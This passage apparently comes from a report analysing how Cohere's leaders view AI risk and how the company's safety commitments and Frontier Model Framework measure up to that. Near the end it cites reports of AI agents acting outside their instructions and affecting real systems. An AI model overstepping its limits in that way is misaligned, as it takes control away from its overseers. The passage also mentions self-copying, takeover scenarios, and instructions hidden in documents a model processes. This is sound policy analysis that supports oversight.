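Before Kon gave his answer about the survey of chief executives, the interviewer asked Gomez a harder question about Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. Hinton, an investor in Cohere, had recently left Google and was warning that AI might threaten humanity.

### Aidan Gomez

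Gomez told VentureBeat that he took Hinton's opinions "extremely seriously" but gave existential risk a lower priority than more immediate dangers, such as synthetic media, false information and the use of models in settings where the stakes are too high. He didn't want Hinton to stop voicing those opinions, saying "We need people focused on a spectrum of risks," but he thought extreme scenarios got more attention than they deserved because of science fiction.

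Gomez had been blunter with the *Financial Times* earlier that month. An open letter signed by Elon Musk and others had called for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use'*, reported that Gomez thought the pause unworkable and a takeover by a superintelligent AGI extremely unlikely. Spending "all of our time" debating extinction, Gomez said, was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". He wanted people to discuss bot farms that flood social media with one opinion, and he proposed countering them by verifying that users are human. He also opposed chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

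In the remarks Mollman quoted, Gomez didn't explain why he thought a takeover was so unlikely. He also told VentureBeat that models would "absolutely" learn to improve themselves and discover knowledge that no human had taught them. Gomez treated this purely as a technical advance, but people who fear losing control of AI often start from the same prediction, because a system that improves itself could advance faster than people can supervise it.

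According to DIGITIMES, he went to the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November hoping that "doomer" talk would not dominate it. He also promised to push for discussion of "practical, near-term harms", the newspaper reported. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there warning of "catastrophic harm".

Gomez's emphasis had changed by 2026. In the Newcomer Pod episode *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (26 June 2026), the host asked him whether AGI had arrived. "In many respects, yes," Gomez said, adding that models could outperform humans at more or less any problem people gave them. This is consistent with his view in 2023, when he had called a takeover improbable, not AGI itself. But it removes one reason for setting the danger aside, that the technology is far off.

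In that interview he stressed the risk of democracies depending on a handful of technology companies, which he called a "single point of failure". He was also less sure about jobs than Kon had been. He said earlier machines such as the loom did one narrow thing, while AI resembles people much more closely and so might displace more of them. He hoped demand for workers would rise instead, but wanted governments to plan retraining and perhaps a basic income or a jobs guarantee.

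In a September essay for Cohere, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he wrote "I do not downplay the risks" and said that AI needs guardrails. He warned that cyberattacks were becoming cheaper faster than defences were improving. He accused the largest AI companies of using fear to win an exemption from competition law and set safety standards for everyone. He compared them to the three credit-rating firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated in 1975. Those firms took payment from the companies whose securities they rated, and they later gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. The comparison is a good argument for independent evaluators, but it has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

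Two days later, The Canadian Press reported the same complaint in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Gomez still did not share Hinton's view, however. That week he challenged doomsday predictions on stage at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026).

### Nick Frosst

Frosst has been firmer and more consistent. He was Hinton's first hire at Google Brain and calls him a dear friend. In June 2024 Hinton spoke at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto, and listed surveillance as one of AI's most urgent problems. He also raised autonomous weapons, corrupted elections and lost jobs, so not all of his concerns were remote. Frosst replied in an interview for BNN Bloomberg's *AI companies focusing on production over promises in 2024* (2024). "We don't think this technology presents a doomsday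 scenario," he said, and named data privacy and security as the real risks. He said "we" and was describing Cohere, so he was plainly dismissing the doomsday scenario on the company's behalf while Kon was president.

That October Frosst told a business audience in Toronto that the industry should stop chasing AGI. He thought companies were spending far too much on it and doubted that it would work. "As a scientist, I really don't think that's ever going to happen," he said (Balakrishnan, 2024, *Cohere's Nick Frosst says it's time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*). He gave a reason in *Can AI Do Good?*, an interview for the May 2026 issue of Maclean's. LLMs produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and Frosst believes such models have fundamental limits, though he didn't say what those limits are. Hinton thinks such models can lead to AGI.

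Within about two months of each other, Frosst said LLMs would not produce AGI and Gomez said that, in many respects, it was already here. Part of their disagreement is over what AGI means. Frosst meant systems at least as smart as humans, while Gomez was thinking of how many separate problems a model can solve. Gomez has the stronger evidence, since he could point to Erdős problems (a well-known collection of mathematical questions) that new models had solved and models six months older could not.

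Frosst also told Maclean's that people "looking to raise lots of money" were behind much of the alarm. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain Hinton well, since he had left Google and invested in a company whose founders disagree with him. It also fits badly with the researcher who quit Anthropic while warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Cohere has its own financial motive to play down the risk, because nervous customers buy less software.

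In June 2026 Frosst spoke to trainees at an AI safety school that Cohere sponsored. Romanska reported that he described scenarios in which machines escape their servers or become self-aware as unrealistic, and pointed instead to energy use, widening inequality and mass-produced misinformation. He listed more near-term harms than he had in 2024, but his view of the extreme scenarios had not changed.

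He also defined safety for the trainees: "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it." The preamble is the standing instructions that a customer writes for a model before anyone uses it. Frosst would set norms there rather than in training, because customers need different ones. For example, a company may want to block hacking tools that a national security agency needs for testing its own defences.

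This definition makes safety depend on the customer's intentions and on whether the model obeys. A model that obeys a criminal would count as safe. Cohere's published policy is stricter, since the company says it works to stop its models from producing child sexual abuse material and targeted hate.

### Sara Hooker

Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, objected to the way people were discussing extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Canadian pioneer of the field, signed it, but Hooker did not. She told a Toronto panel that this was partly because the statement was short enough for a speaker to recite in full on stage, according to *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious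 discussion’ on AI risk* (Brownell, 2023).

Hooker wanted researchers to explain AI's present risks and benefits well enough for governments to act on them. Her criticism of the statement is partly fair, because a minister can't learn from a single sentence what to fund or forbid. But its brevity also let people with very different views sign it together, and it could still be correct despite being too short to guide policy. Brownell counted Hooker among those who thought the apocalyptic scenarios got too much attention, though she did not call them impossible in the remarks Brownell quoted.

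### What Cohere signed

Cohere joined three sets of voluntary commitments while Kon was president. The White House and Seoul texts list companies, not executives, and Gomez supplied Cohere's statement for the Canadian one. None of the published texts credits Kon with a role in the commitments.

On 12 September 2023 Cohere was one of eight companies, along with IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, to make promises to the US government, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The detailed terms are in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The companies agreed to red-team new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. Where relevant to a model's abilities and use, they would pay significant attention to:

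- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish reports on significant new models, with the results of their safety tests.

Seven other companies had signed a similar text that July, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything yet released, including GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. It therefore covered Cohere's Command R+, which would probably have fallen outside the July terms because it trailed its best rivals.

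Two weeks after the White House event, Cohere was among the first signatories of a Canadian code, as BetaKit's *Canada launches voluntary code of conduct for the responsible use of AI* reported. Its six principles were accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness. In the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), Gomez welcomed the code and named bias and human oversight as the key issues. The government intended the code to serve until the AI law in Bill C-27 took effect, but the bill lapsed and the commitments remained voluntary.

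In May 2024, Cohere and 15 other organisations agreed to a more demanding set of commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, set thresholds at which such risks became intolerable, and give examples of situations that crossed them. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies did not define severe risks, but ministers at the same summit gave examples, including help with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

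### The Secure AI Frontier Model Framework

Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025, during the French summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) linked the framework to the Seoul commitments and wrote that the company was "not focused on speculative risks" but on practical problems that businesses and governments face today.

In its framework, Cohere (2025) divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as generating code for cybercrime, and harmful output in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. It also includes security threats to the system around the model, such as an attacker stealing the model, corrupting its training data or hiding instructions in a document that the model processes.

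The company then judges how likely and severe each harm would be in the setting where a customer uses the model. It gives four examples.

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misusing a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
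| Malware | Misusing a model to write code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the likelihoods as low because employers usually place controls on their staff. It acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile. Relying on those controls is reasonable for a bank's internal assistant, but it works poorly for models that anyone can download, which now include Command A+.

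Before a major release, Cohere tests the model's performance and safety, and outside specialists try to break into the software package that contains it. The company's "bright line" for release is that the tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. If a new model did noticeably worse, Cohere would investigate and fix the problem before releasing it. Gomez delegated the final decision to Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist at the time, so it was made outside Kon's side of the business.

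A rule like this stops quality from slipping, but it can miss danger that comes from greater ability. Suppose an old model refuses 95 of every 100 requests for malware, and the code it writes for the other five doesn't run. Its successor also refuses 95, but its code works. A test that counts refusals would show no regression, although the new model is more dangerous. The rule also assumes that the previous model was safe enough to be the standard.

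Cohere discusses catastrophic risk mainly to explain why its approach differs from that of other developers. They set thresholds for abilities such as helping to make weapons or self-replicating, and treat a model that reaches one as an unacceptable risk unless they add safeguards. Cohere grants that long-term risks deserve consideration but argues that research on them is immature. For example, it faults research on biological weapons risk for ignoring the steps beyond getting information and for not systematically comparing LLMs with tools such as the internet. It therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

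The complaint about the research was partly justified in early 2025. But Cohere had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and give examples of intolerable situations, and the framework contains neither. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Cohere among twelve companies with such policies. METR also noted that every policy studied in its original 2024 report used capability thresholds.

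Cohere has two defences. The Seoul signatories could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and the framework contains an explanation. The commitments also applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Gomez said in June 2026 that Cohere was not competing "at the very frontier". The second defence may not last, since the company's October 2026 funding is meant to pay for frontier models.

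### Near-term and existential risk

The case for Cohere's priorities is strongest for harms that a developer can measure and reduce. A developer can count how often a model ranks equally good résumés differently, change the training data and count again, but it has no similar test for whether it has halved the chance of extinction. A biased hiring model also harms the applicants it rejects now, and the company that built it is well placed to help them.

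People outside the industry make a similar case. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of AI companies, argued that AI is already doing harm and that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thought some of Coxon's claims were true and others speculative.

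Supporters of the statement that Hinton signed can reply that a harm doesn't have to be likely to be worth preventing. Governments prepare for nuclear war without expecting one this year. If the chance that AI kills everyone were one in a thousand, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be 8 million lives. Gomez's phrase "exceptionally improbable" therefore doesn't settle whether the risk deserves effort, unless he means a probability far below one in a thousand. The weakness of the supporters' argument is that nobody knows the true probability, and a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any expense.

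But testing for dangerous abilities doesn't require estimating the odds of extinction. A developer can observe today whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so this risk meets Cohere's own standard for one worth studying. If research on these abilities is immature, that is a reason to improve it. Cohere had agreed with the White House to examine self-copying, on the same list as bias. The list is also evidence that the two kinds of work need not compete, since one testing team can do both.

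AI agents have already acted outside their instructions and affected real computer systems, as METR reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) and Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026). These incidents were far from a takeover, but they make Frosst's confidence about machines that escape their servers look premature.

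Private deployment protects a bank's data, but it doesn't make the model do what the bank intended. An agent that can move money or edit records can do damage even if no data leaves the bank. Cohere lists "excessive agency" among the risks of deployment, and its safeguards include isolating the model to prevent unintended connections to other systems. On its hosted service, Cohere can also watch for abuse and cut off an account. In a private deployment, it can't see what the model is doing, so the bank has to notice and stop problems itself.
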